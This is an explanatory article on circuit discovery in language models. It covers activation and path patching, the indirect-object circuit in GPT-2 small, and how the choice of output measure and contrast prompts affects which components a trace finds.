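# Choosing the starting point for circuit discovery in language models

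## What a circuit is and where a trace can begin

Circuit discovery is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A researcher picks one behaviour of a language model, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and looks for the circuit, the small part of the network that produces it. The search usually runs backwards, starting from a signal on which the behaviour depends, then finding the parts of the network that feed that signal, then the parts that feed those. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) reviewed several such studies in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* and found that they followed the same steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out and a number that measures it. They then decide how finely to divide the model.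 Finally, they run a long series of interventions to remove the parts that the behaviour doesn't depend on.

### The model as a graph

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score for every token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, which is a learned vector for the token and its position. The components of each layer read from the residual stream and add their results to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

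The components are of two kinds. An MLP block (a small feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position the head computes a query, a key and a value, all by multiplying the residual stream by learned matrices. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives an attention score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head's output at position i is then

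output(i) = W_O · Σ_j A(i, j) · W_V · x(j)

where x(j) is the residual stream at position j, A(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, and W_V and W_O are the matrices that read the value and write the result. Queries and keys enter only through A, so they settle where the head reads from. Values settle what it carries across. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs add up.

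After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the final residual stream is a sum, each logit is approximately a sum with one term per component. The normalisation keeps this from being exact.

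It is therefore natural to draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. Edges can skip layers because whatever a component adds stays in the residual stream until something removes it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this literature studies, has 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and 12 MLP blocks. Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 edges in their version of its graph. Another researcher might draw the graph differently, with separate nodes for queries, keys and values, for every token position, or for single neurons.

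A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. This definition comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), and *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same one. Wang and colleagues also made the definition testable. They leave the components in the circuit unchanged, replace the output of every other attention head with its average over a reference set of prompts, and check what the model now predicts. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is enough to produce it on the prompts tested, though a smaller set of components might also be enough.

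A circuit can be a very small part of a model. In one task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For this task, the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found.

### Why a trace needs one number

To determine which components are responsible for a behaviour, a researcher has to measure the behaviour as a single number, called the target. GPT-2 small returns about 50,000 logits at every position, and an intervention anywhere in the network is likely to shift most of them a little. Reducing these logits to one number lets the researcher compare heads by how far an intervention on each one moves it. Gradient methods also require a target, since they differentiate one number with respect to everything upstream of it.

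The field's standard example is the indirect object task, which Wang and colleagues introduced. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The subject, John, appears twice, while the indirect object, Mary, appears once. A simple rule solves the task: collect the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, each a single token long so that positions line up across prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task because a single-token answer is easy to score and the template varies in ways the experimenter controls.

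The target in the original study is the logit difference, logit(Mary) − logit(John). Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, which makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John, and the right name beat the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Yet the mean probability of the right name was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model. The figures probably differ because the logit difference compares only the two names. A prompt on which the model gives its top score to "the" still counts as a success if Mary scores higher than John. Tracing from the logit difference will therefore find the parts of the model that favor one name over the other, but will tend to miss the parts that make a name likely to come next at all.

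### Activation patching

Once the researcher has chosen a target, they can intervene with activation patching, which replaces an activation inside the model with the value it took in another run. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the experiment as two prompts and three forward passes. In the running example, the contrast prompt changes the expected answer to "John": "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to".

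1. Clean run. Run the model on the original prompt, store the activations and note the target, T_clean.
2. Contrast run. Run the model on the contrast prompt and note the same target, T_contrast. It is still logit(Mary) − logit(John), so it should now be negative.
3. Patched run. Run the contrast prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component with its stored value from the clean run. Let everything after it recompute, and note T_patched.

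The effect of the component is the change in the target:

effect = T_patched − T_contrast

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) divide the raw effect, T_patched − T_contrast, by T_clean − T_contrast, so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is 3.5 on the clean run and −3.5 on the contrast run, and that patching one head brings it to −1.4. The raw effect is 2.1 and the full gap is 7, so this head alone recovers 30% of the gap. A component that works against the right answer gets a negative score. Repeating the patched run for every component gives a map of the model with one score per node.

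Patching also works in the other direction, from the contrast run into the clean one, and the two directions can give quite different results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call clean-into-contrast patching denoising and contrast-into-clean patching noising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain that behaviour.

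They illustrate the gap with a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the contrast prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, since breaking any of them breaks the answer. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head alone still leaves "Peace" missing. When two components do the same job in parallel, denoising identifies both because restoring either one helps, while noising either one changes nothing as long as the other still works. Denoising can also mislead because a late component's clean output already contains the results of all the clean components it read from, so a strong effect in layer 10 does not mean that layers 0 to 9 contributed nothing.

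Patching can also replace more than one component at a time. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) overwrites the residual stream at a given layer, once at all the positions where the two prompts have different tokens and once at all the others, and records the change in the target logit each time. Comparing the two changes layer by layer can show roughly where information moves from the differing tokens to other positions. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse sweeps like this before patching single heads. At any scale, patching finds only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of contrast prompt affects which parts it finds.

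### Tracing the name circuit by hand

Patching a whole component cannot separate what the component does directly from what later components do with its output. It can also miss important parts. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the second "John" for "Mary" and patched the attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, only one of the three heads that write the correct name into the output stood out.

Wang and colleagues had designed a finer tool for this, path patching, which changes what one head sends to one chosen receiver and leaves its other routes alone. The receiver may be the final residual stream, or the query, key or value input of a later head. Their contrast prompts use three unrelated names, so that no name in the sentence is the right answer. The procedure has three stages:

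1. Run the model on the original and on the contrast prompt, and store both sets of activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head set to its contrast value and every other head frozen at its original value. MLP blocks and normalisations recompute. Record the value that arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more with the receiver set to that recorded value, let everything after it respond, and read the logit difference.

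A large drop means the direct route from sender to receiver carries something the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Wang and colleagues began at the output. They used the final residual stream as the receiver and each head in turn as the sender. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 produced large drops (the layer comes first, then the head, both counted from zero). At the last position, these three heads attend mostly to Mary, with an average weight of 0.59, and they copy what they attend to, so they are called "name movers". When Wang and colleagues passed a name through the value and output matrices of one of these heads, the name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had the opposite effect and lowered the score of the name they attended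 to.

This identifies the heads that write "Mary", but doesn't explain why they attend to Mary rather than John. The explanation had to lie in the name movers' queries, keys or values. The values seemed only to copy tokens. The key at "Mary" was also an unlikely source, because each position in this kind of transformer can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so nothing at "Mary" can reflect John's reappearance later in the sentence. That left the query at the last position. When Wang and colleagues patched paths into the queries, four heads stood out: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching the paths from these heads shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John", so they called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.

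These four attend mainly to the second "John". To learn what they pass on, Wang and colleagues patched their outputs from specially built prompts in which the identity of the repeated name, the position of its first occurrence, or both had changed. The resulting logit difference came close to

2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

where each variable is 1 when the signal is intact and −1 when inverted, and identity is 0 when the name is random. Where John first occurred counts for more than the name itself, which few people would have guessed from the simple rule above.

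The next receiver was the value input of the S-inhibition heads at the second "John", which four heads fed. Two of them, called duplicate token heads, attend back to the first "John". The other two attend to the word just after the first "John", as induction heads usually do. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever followed it. It can only do this if the following word has already been marked as coming after "John". The last receiver was therefore the induction heads' keys at that word, where path patching found heads 4.11 and 2.2, which attend mainly to the previous token. The trace had then reached the words of the prompt.

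The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, or 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. Run on its own, it comes within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, which Wang and colleagues report as 87% of the model's performance. But when they removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little took over the copying. Eight of these "backup" heads are in the final count. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would hurt the circuit and the full model by different amounts, and found gaps of up to 3.09. The model clearly has routes to the answer that the circuit leaves out. The MLP blocks stayed in place throughout, and removing all of those after the first layer destroys the behaviour, so the circuit also leaves their contribution unexplained.

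*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the technique from one sender and its receivers to any set of paths between input and output. A hypothesis is then a claim that certain paths matter and no others do. The experimenter tests it by feeding the contrast input to all the other paths and measuring how much the output changes. The paper applied this test to the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model. The account scored 28.2% on a scale where 100% means the model's loss stays the same on every example and 0% means the account does no better than ignoring the induction heads. A revised account scored 48.6%, and its main change was to let the induction heads also read their inputs through other first-layer heads. So an account can include the right heads and still describe their connections poorly.

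Only the first step of the name-circuit trace started from the output. The later steps started from queries, then values, then keys, which are internal signals that could be identified only after the previous step had found the heads they belong to. At every step, Wang and colleagues still measured the logit difference, after the altered signal had passed through the rest of the model. They could instead have measured the name movers' attention to Mary, as Heimersheim and Nanda suggest for finding the subcircuit that controls such a head. The two measures may rank heads differently. A head might pull a name mover's attention well away from Mary while the backup heads keep the logit difference nearly unchanged, and that head would then seem unimportant in a trace scored on the logits.

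### Three places to begin

| The trace begins at | Question it answers | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| The output | Why this token? | What puts Mary's logit above John's? |
| An internal signal | Why this internal state? | What makes head 9.9 attend to Mary? |
| A piece of the input | What becomes of this piece of input? | Which components use the second "John", and what for? |

Researchers usually start at the output, partly because this requires no prior knowledge of the model's internals. It is also easy to automate. The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues begins at the output node, tests each incoming edge by patching, drops those whose effect falls below a threshold, and repeats the process at the remaining nodes. The drawback of starting at the output is that every component is scored by its effect on the answer for the chosen prompts.

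To start inside the model, the researcher must already have a signal worth explaining. It might be an attention score, a feature (a sparsely active unit learned by an auxiliary model) or the projection of the residual stream onto a probe direction, which a trained linear classifier uses to detect a concept. This suits cases where the internal state itself is of interest, or where no single output token expresses the behaviour. The trace can find only components upstream of the signal. For example, a trace from head 9.9's attention can reach the S-inhibition heads and the duplicate token heads, but not head 10.7, which is in a later layer and lowers the answer's logit. A separate experiment is needed to show that the model goes on to use the signal.

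A trace from the input runs forwards, and it could help explain a result from Wang and colleagues. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The model then gave John a higher probability than Mary in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the change. Wang and colleagues based this attack on their knowledge of the circuit, but the circuit could not fully explain the result, because no prompt used in the trace contained a second "Mary". The S-inhibition heads also attended to that word. Tracing forwards from it would be the direct way to find which other components use it. The researcher would still need a downstream target, because without one the trace returns every activation that the extra word changes, and many of those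 may not affect which name the model predicts.

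## Choosing the output token and the measure

Setting the target for a trace from the output takes four steps:

1. Confirm that the model shows the behaviour on the prompts to be traced.
2. Find the token position at which the model decides the answer.
3. Choose the token or tokens that count as the answer, and usually an alternative to compare them with.
4. Choose the measure that turns their scores into the target.

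Most of these choices are easy for the name task, because the answer is a single token that comes straight after the prompt, and John is the obvious alternative to Mary. Few other behaviours have all of these properties.

### Confirming the behaviour and finding the position

Patching returns scores for any target, even when the model can't do the task. A simple way to check that it can is to compute the target on both prompts of every pair. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which compares circuits across paraphrases, uses the logit difference for this check. The logit difference should change sign between the two prompts, and the gap between its two values is the signal available to patching. When that gap is close to zero, dividing by it to normalise the scores makes them erratic.

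The check should cover individual prompts as well as the average. Zhang and Nanda studied factual recall on 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the GPT-2 family, got only 49.0% of the answers right. An average over such a set mixes cases where the model retrieves the fact with cases where it doesn't. Keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly avoids this problem, but the circuit then describes only successes, and the researcher can't assume that the same parts are at work when the model fails.

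The logits at each position score the next token, so the position to measure is the one just before the answer. In the name task, this is the last token of the prompt. A chat model, however, might begin with "The answer is" or an opening quotation mark, and then the logits at the end of the prompt are a poor measure of the answer. One remedy is to add that opening to the end of the prompt, so that the answer comes next.

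Another way to choose the token is to compare the model's output with an alternative and find where they differ. Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution*, a tutorial for a software library that scores how much each input token affects an output, does this for a translation into Italian. The English sentence, "I said hi to the manager", leaves the manager's gender open. The model writes "il manager" (masculine), and the alternative is "la manager" (feminine). The model strongly prefers "il" to "la", and the choice of article has almost no effect on the tokens that follow. To learn why the model made the manager a man, a researcher should therefore trace from the article rather than from "manager", which is the same in both translations.

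When a model works through a problem step by step, its final answer may only repeat a result that it wrote several lines earlier. A trace from the final answer would then find heads that copy the result, and the researcher would have to move the target back to where the result first appears.

Components can also act at positions other than the target's. In the name circuit, for example, the duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and the name movers at the last token. Many automated methods give each component one score for the whole prompt. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) scored edges separately for each position, or for each span of tokens with the same role when prompts varied in length. Their circuits had a better trade-off between size and faithfulness, which is how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's target.

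### The model's own prediction or the correct answer

When a model answers a prompt correctly, its top prediction is the correct answer, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between them. When it answers incorrectly, tracing from each token gives a different explanation. Suppose the model continues "John gave a drink to" with "the" when the correct answer is "Mary". Tracing from "the" finds the components that favour an article at this point in the sentence, while tracing from "Mary" finds the components that raise its logit, though not enough. To explain the error, the researcher should trace the difference between the two logits, because the error is that "the" has a higher logit than "Mary".

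By default, Inseq traces the probability of the token the model produced, which helps identify the inputs that led to it. To investigate why the model produced that token instead of another, Inseq subtracts the other token's probability. Tracing the model's own prediction requires no labeled answers, so it also works on open-ended text. However, the target can change between prompts, so an average over prompts may combine the circuit for "Mary" with the circuit for "the".

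Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had to make most of these choices in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, which studies language models that keep a memory of past conversations. The model makes three kinds of call. Write extracts facts from a conversation, Manage decides whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored fact, and Read answers a question from the stored facts. Each call returns JSON, a text format that uses braces and quotation marks, so the model's first tokens would normally be punctuation. Mao and colleagues therefore put the opening of the JSON into the prompt. The Manage prompt ends with `{"event":"`, so the model's next token begins ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. The Read prompt ends with `{"answer":"`, and the Write prompt ends with the word "User", which starts a fact about the user.

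At that position, they took the model's most probable tokens, up to five, until these covered at least 80% of the probability. They kept only prompts that the model handled correctly, as judged by the larger Qwen-3 32B, and dropped any on which the top prediction was still a brace or a quotation mark. They then sampled 200 of the remaining prompts for each operation and model size. They argue that, because of the filter, the model's top prediction is also the correct answer.

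This is convincing for Manage, where a single token distinguishes the four decisions, but less so for Write. The judge assessed the whole fact, while the trace starts from the first token after "User", which the paper describes as a verb. If the fact is that the user is planning a trip to Hawaii, the place name comes several tokens later. The circuit may therefore reflect how the model begins a sentence about the user more than how it picks out Hawaii.

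Mao and colleagues tested the circuits with a different measure. They switched off the ten most important features of each circuit and recorded the change in the probability of the top token, compared with switching off random features from the same layers. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the gap was 0.259 for Manage and 0.004 for Write. At 4 billion parameters, the gap for Write was 0.697. They conclude that small models can route memories before they can reliably extract them. But a probability can't fall by more than its starting value, so gaps from different models are comparable only if the top token started with about the same probability in each.

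### Answers of several tokens

When the answer is longer than one token, researchers usually trace only the first. *Beyond Patching* does so for tasks with long country names. This works as long as the candidates have different first tokens. It would probably fail for South Africa and South Korea, because both names start with "South" and the logit difference between a token and itself is always zero. The researcher should then add "South" to the prompt and trace the next token.

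Even a first token that differs between candidates may carry only part of the answer. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) used a measure of the next token to trace how gemma-2-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model, adds numbers of up to eight digits. If a model writes one digit per token, the first token of its answer to 47 + 58 is the "1" in 105. A trace from that token could reveal how the model determines that the sum is over 99, but it would be a poor guide to how the model gets the final 5.

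A measure of the whole answer adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log P(answer) = log P(a₁ | prompt) + log P(a₂ | prompt, a₁) + …

To compute the summed log probability of an answer's tokens, the researcher appends the answer to the prompt and runs the model once. Subtracting the same sum for another answer gives a contrast between two complete answers. But the sum combines predictions made at different positions, possibly by different components. If a patch makes the first token less likely and the second more likely by the same factor, the sum doesn't change. It is therefore worth checking the separate terms before relying on the total.

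Other behaviours have many correct answers, each one token long. "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" can end in any number from 18 to 99. For these behaviours, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses a probability difference, the total probability of the correct tokens minus that of the competing ones. After "The book on the table", the correct tokens are singular verbs and the competing ones are plural verbs.

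They also describe a version that sums the logits in each set. If the sets differ in size, adding the same number to every logit changes the difference between the sums, even though it doesn't change the probabilities. The war example has 82 correct endings and 18 wrong ones, so adding 1 to every logit raises the difference by 64. Averaging the logits in each set avoids this.

### What each measure leaves out

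Five measures are in common use. In the table, z(t) is the logit of token t, a is the answer, b is the alternative, P is the model's original probability distribution and Q is the distribution after an intervention. Logarithms are natural.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | z(a) | Every other token, so it can change when the output doesn't |
| Logit difference | z(a) − z(b) | Any change that a and b share, and all tokens besides these two |
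| Probability | P(a) = e^z(a) / Σₜ e^z(t) | Which competitor gained or lost, and most changes when P(a) is near 0 or 1 |
| Log-probability | log P(a) = z(a) − log Σₜ e^z(t) | Which competitor gained or lost, and most changes when P(a) is near 1 |
| KL divergence | Σₜ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t)) | Whether the change helped or hurt the answer, and which tokens it affected |

The logit difference is also the logarithm of P(a)/P(b), since the sum over the vocabulary cancels. Each logit is approximately a sum with one term per component, so the logit difference is too. A head that adds 2 to the logit difference does so regardless of what the other heads have contributed, provided they don't respond to the change.

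The effect of a small rise in the logit z(a) on the probability P(a) depends on how large P(a) already is. P(a) increases by about P(a) × (1 − P(a)) times the rise, a factor of 0.25 when P(a) is 0.5 and about 0.01 when P(a) is 0.01. If the measure is probability, a head that raises z(a) by the same amount on two prompts can therefore look important on one and negligible on the other.

The logit difference can also make a patch that damages the model look partly successful. Suppose the difference is −3.5 on the contrast run and 3.5 on the clean run. If the damage leaves both names with equal logits, the difference rises to 0. On the normalised scale this counts as recovering half of the gap, even though the patch has restored no information about Mary. Checking the two logits separately, or the log-probability of the answer, usually reveals this.

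### Four components, five measures

A small invented example shows how far the measures can disagree. A model has just three possible next tokens, with logits of 4 for "Mary", 3 for "John" and 2 for "the". The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Four components are at work:

- N adds 3 to the logits of both names.
- M adds 2 to the logit of Mary.
- S takes 1 from the logit of Mary.
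- D writes an internal signal that a name has been repeated, and adds nothing to any logit.

Without N, M and S, both names would have a logit of 0. N raises both logits to 3, M raises Mary's logit to 5, and S lowers it to 4.

Now remove one component at a time and hold the others at their original outputs. Removing N leaves logits of 1, 0 and 2, so "the" becomes the top prediction and Mary's probability falls to 0.245. The KL divergence compares the old distribution with the new one, term by term:

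0.665 × log(0.665/0.245) + 0.245 × log(0.245/0.090) + 0.090 × log(0.090/0.665) ≈ 0.665 + 0.245 − 0.180 = 0.73

Removing M leaves logits of 2, 3 and 2, and John becomes the top prediction. Removing S leaves 5, 3 and 2. The full results are:

| Component removed | Change in Mary's logit | Change in logit difference | Mary's probability (from 0.665) | Change in log-probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
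| N | −3 | 0 | 0.245 | −1.00 | 0.73 |
| M | −2 | −2 | 0.212 | −1.14 | 0.47 |
| S | +1 | +1 | 0.844 | +0.24 | 0.10 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.665 | 0 | 0 |

N ranks first by Mary's logit and by KL divergence. M ranks first by logit difference, where N scores zero, and narrowly first by probability and log-probability. Each ranking is correct, but the measures capture different effects. N does much to make the model produce a name but doesn't affect the choice between Mary and John.

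The choice of alternative token matters as much as the choice of measure. If the researcher uses the difference between Mary and "the", removing N changes it by −3, and N ranks first again. Mao and colleagues' rule would also include N. Mary alone covers only 66.5% of the probability, so the rule adds John, and N supports both tokens.

D scores zero in every column because the table counts only what each component writes directly to the logits. If M reads D's signal, and the researcher lets M's output change when D is removed, part of M's effect will show up under D. Wang and colleagues were able to work back from the name movers to the duplicate token heads in this way. But if no component uses the signal on this prompt, or another component supplies the same signal, D will not show up in any measure of the output. A researcher who wants to know how the model detects repeated names has to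 start the trace from the signal.

### Experiments with probability and logit difference

Zhang and Nanda compared the measures on real models in 2023. In the factual-recall task, they patched the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL at every token position, five neighbouring layers at a time. According to an earlier hypothesis, the model retrieves the fact at the last token of the subject. Measured by probability, the effects at that token added up to 4.33 times those at the middle tokens of the subject. Measured by logit difference, the ratio was only 1.22. With a different way of corrupting the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect when measured by logit difference. The experiment can't show which measure is right, because nobody knows independently where GPT-2 XL retrieves these facts. But the hypothesis looks much better supported when the effects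 are measured only by probability.

Their second experiment was the head-by-head patching of the name task, where the important heads were already known. They restored clean outputs in the contrast run and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. The test case was heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower Mary's score. Logit difference and KL divergence detected both, but probability missed 11.10. Probability and logit difference detected the same number of heads in each of the other classes.

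Head 11.10 went undetected because Mary's probability on the contrast prompt already averaged only 0.03, and no patch could lower it by more than that. Detection required a drop of 0.027, which would have taken the probability almost to zero, and patching 11.10 lowered it by 0.022. Zhang and Nanda then used contrast prompts with three unrelated names, on which the probability of the original answer was just 0.0005. With these prompts, neither negative head could be detected by measuring probability, but both could still be detected by measuring the logit difference.

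This problem arises when the run that receives the patch gives the answer almost no probability. It is less serious when patching from the contrast run into the clean run, because removing a negative head can raise the answer's probability. In the worked example, removing S raises it from 0.665 to 0.844. The finding is therefore a strong reason not to use probability when restoring clean activations, and a weaker one when removing them.

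Zhang and Nanda generally recommend the logit difference. Their main argument is that it cancels the effect of heads like N, which matter to the model but shouldn't count as part of a circuit for choosing between two names. They also consider KL divergence reasonable for circuit discovery.

### The case for KL divergence

In the same year, Conmy and colleagues preferred a different measure, KL divergence, which they describe as the least flawed of those they tried. Their search algorithm scores each edge by how much removing it raises the KL divergence from the full model. This measure doesn't require choosing right and wrong tokens, so it applies to any next-token prediction. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the circuit's predictions match the model's exactly.

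The logit difference has no such limit. A search that maximizes it will remove any component that works against the answer. In the worked example, it would remove S, and the difference between Mary and John would rise from 1 to 2. The circuit would then do the task better than the model it is meant to explain. Conmy and colleagues saw this on the name task, where small circuits reached logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. This kind of search did not find the negative heads at any threshold.

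They tried two ways to repair it. The first was to keep the circuit's logit difference close to the full model's, but this was unstable, and in one run the value moved between 1.5 and 5.0. The second was to keep every edge whose removal changed the logit difference enough in either direction. This did even worse than the original version on the name task.

They also measured how well each search separated the edges of circuits that researchers had found by hand from all other edges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the name task their algorithm scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference. On the task with the years of a war it scored 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46 with a probability difference. For a gradient-based method that they ran for comparison, however, the order was reversed. It scored 0.79 with KL divergence and 0.84 with the logit difference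 on the name task, and it did slightly better with the task's own measure on the two other language tasks as well. The advantage of KL divergence therefore depends on the search method. (A gradient method has a further difficulty with KL divergence, whose gradient vanishes when the two distributions are identical.)

Searching with KL divergence didn't always find circuits that could do the task either. Conmy and colleagues also searched for circuits in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions with the right variable name. The full model's mean logit difference was 0.48 in favour of the right name. A circuit of 34 edges, found with KL divergence, had a mean of −1.7, so it tended to score wrong names above the right one. A search with the logit difference found a circuit of 98 edges with a mean of 0.32. Its larger size may account for some of the improvement, but it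 was closer to the full model even by KL divergence, at 0.67 against 1.2 for the smaller circuit.

KL divergence did not make the negative heads easy to find either. On the name task, they appeared only at a low threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also contained many heads Wang and colleagues had not identified. This may be because, for small changes in the logits, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so weaker components drop out first as the threshold rises. In the worked example, S changes Mary's logit by a third as much as N does, but its KL divergence is less than a seventh of N's.

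The best argument for the logit difference is still that it measures only what the researcher asked about. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so a search that uses it has to keep N to reproduce the probability of "the". That is right if the aim is to explain the full prediction, but it adds irrelevant parts to an explanation of why the model chose Mary over John. The overshoot that Conmy and colleagues found comes from the rule for removing edges, and other rules are possible. Wu and colleagues, for example, score all the edges before removing any, then keep those with the largest absolute scores. S would have a good chance of staying in such a circuit, because removing it changes the logit difference by 1.

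### Later practice

These are early results, from a few tasks and from models with at most 6 billion parameters. Later papers haven't settled on one measure, though the logit difference remains the usual choice when the answer and its alternative are single tokens. *Beyond Patching* treats it as the standard signal for tasks of this type. Wu and colleagues list it as a common choice beside their probability difference. They also mention the earlier recommendations of KL divergence but report numerical problems with it.

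Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured how serious such problems are. PyTorch is the software library most researchers use to run these models. When two distributions are nearly the same, the usual formulas compute a tiny KL divergence by adding and subtracting much larger numbers, and the rounding errors can exceed the result. In the worked example, a component that changed Mary's logit by 0.001 would produce a KL divergence of about 0.0000001, close to the precision limit of standard 32-bit arithmetic, but the logit difference would still change by 0.001.

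They removed edges one at a time, mostly in GPT-2 models, with an existing circuit-discovery library, and counted a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%. In 32-bit arithmetic, the library's scores were wrong for 19% of edges on the name task in GPT-2 small, 46% on the task with the years of a war, and 59% on the name task in the larger GPT-2 medium. But nearly all edges have tiny effects, and the errors were in scores below about 0.000001. The 1,000 highest-scoring edges were the same as in an accurate calculation, so the errors matter mainly to people who set a very low threshold.

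The damage was greater in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common for large models. On GPT-2 medium, only 38% of the top 1,000 edges were correct. Yang and colleagues fixed this by computing the KL divergence directly from the logits, without first rounding them to probabilities, and 99.9% of the top 1,000 were then correct. The standard advice is to set negative values to zero, but this leaves the other errors in place.

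Several recent papers report more than one measure. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) counts an answer as correct if its logit is higher than those of a fixed list of alternatives, and adds KL divergence because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a circuit reproduces the model's output. *IBCircuit* (2026) reports KL divergence for circuits of different sizes, along with either the logit difference or the probability of a correct year, depending on the task. Adding a measure takes little extra computation, since all of them are calculated from the same logits, and it can show a difference that another measure misses. In the worked example, a circuit containing only M and S has a logit difference of exactly 1, the same as the full model, but its KL divergence from the full model is 0.73 and its top prediction is "the".

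## Choosing the prompts and what to contrast them with

A logit difference compares two answers. Patching adds a comparison between two prompts, and whatever the prompts share cancels out. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which should continue with "Rome". If the contrast prompt is the same phrase in Italian, patching finds where the model stores the language. If it is "The Louvre is in", patching finds the components that handle the landmark and recall its location. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" finds the components that determine which fact the model retrieves. None of these pairs can reveal a component that behaves the same way for every sentence about a landmark.

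### Three contrasts for one sentence

The name task allows many contrasts. Here are three for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

| Change | Contrast prompt, shortened | Answer | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the repeated name | Mary and John … Mary gave | John | Which name repeats, and where it first occurred |
| Replace all names | Alice and Bob … Carol gave | None | The names, and whether any name repeats |
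| Change the form | John and Mary … John gave | Mary | The order of the first two names |

Swapping the repeated name changes a single token. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, every activation before the swapped token is identical in the two runs, and patching it does nothing. The previous-token heads in the name circuit act at the word after the first "John", so they score exactly zero there with this contrast, even though the circuit depends on them. The swap does show how the model uses the repeated name to choose between the first two names.

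Replacing all the names changes the activations from the first name onwards, so it can reveal far more of the circuit. But it doesn't show what each component tracks, because a head that detects repetition and a head that carries the word "Mary" both respond to the change. It still misses components that only predict that some name should come next, since their effects cancel out.

The third contrast keeps the answer the same, so the logit difference should be similar on both prompts, but patching between them can still have large effects. Wang and colleagues' formula for the signal from the S-inhibition heads was 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity. Copying these heads' outputs from the reordered prompt into the original one inverts the position signal and leaves the identity signal intact. The formula then gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, so the model should prefer John, although it prefers Mary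 on both unpatched prompts. Swapping the repeated name inverts both signals and gives −3.30, which doesn't separate them.

Seth and colleagues' toolkit, *CircuitKIT* (2026), finds circuits using prompt changes that alter the answer. It uses changes that preserve the answer only to test whether a finished circuit is robust, and it warns users who try to trace from a pair with the same answer. This is a sensible default, since there is almost no gap between the two outputs by which to normalise the scores. But the reordered sentence shows that two signals can matter a great deal and still cancel in the output, and the unnormalised effects would reveal them.

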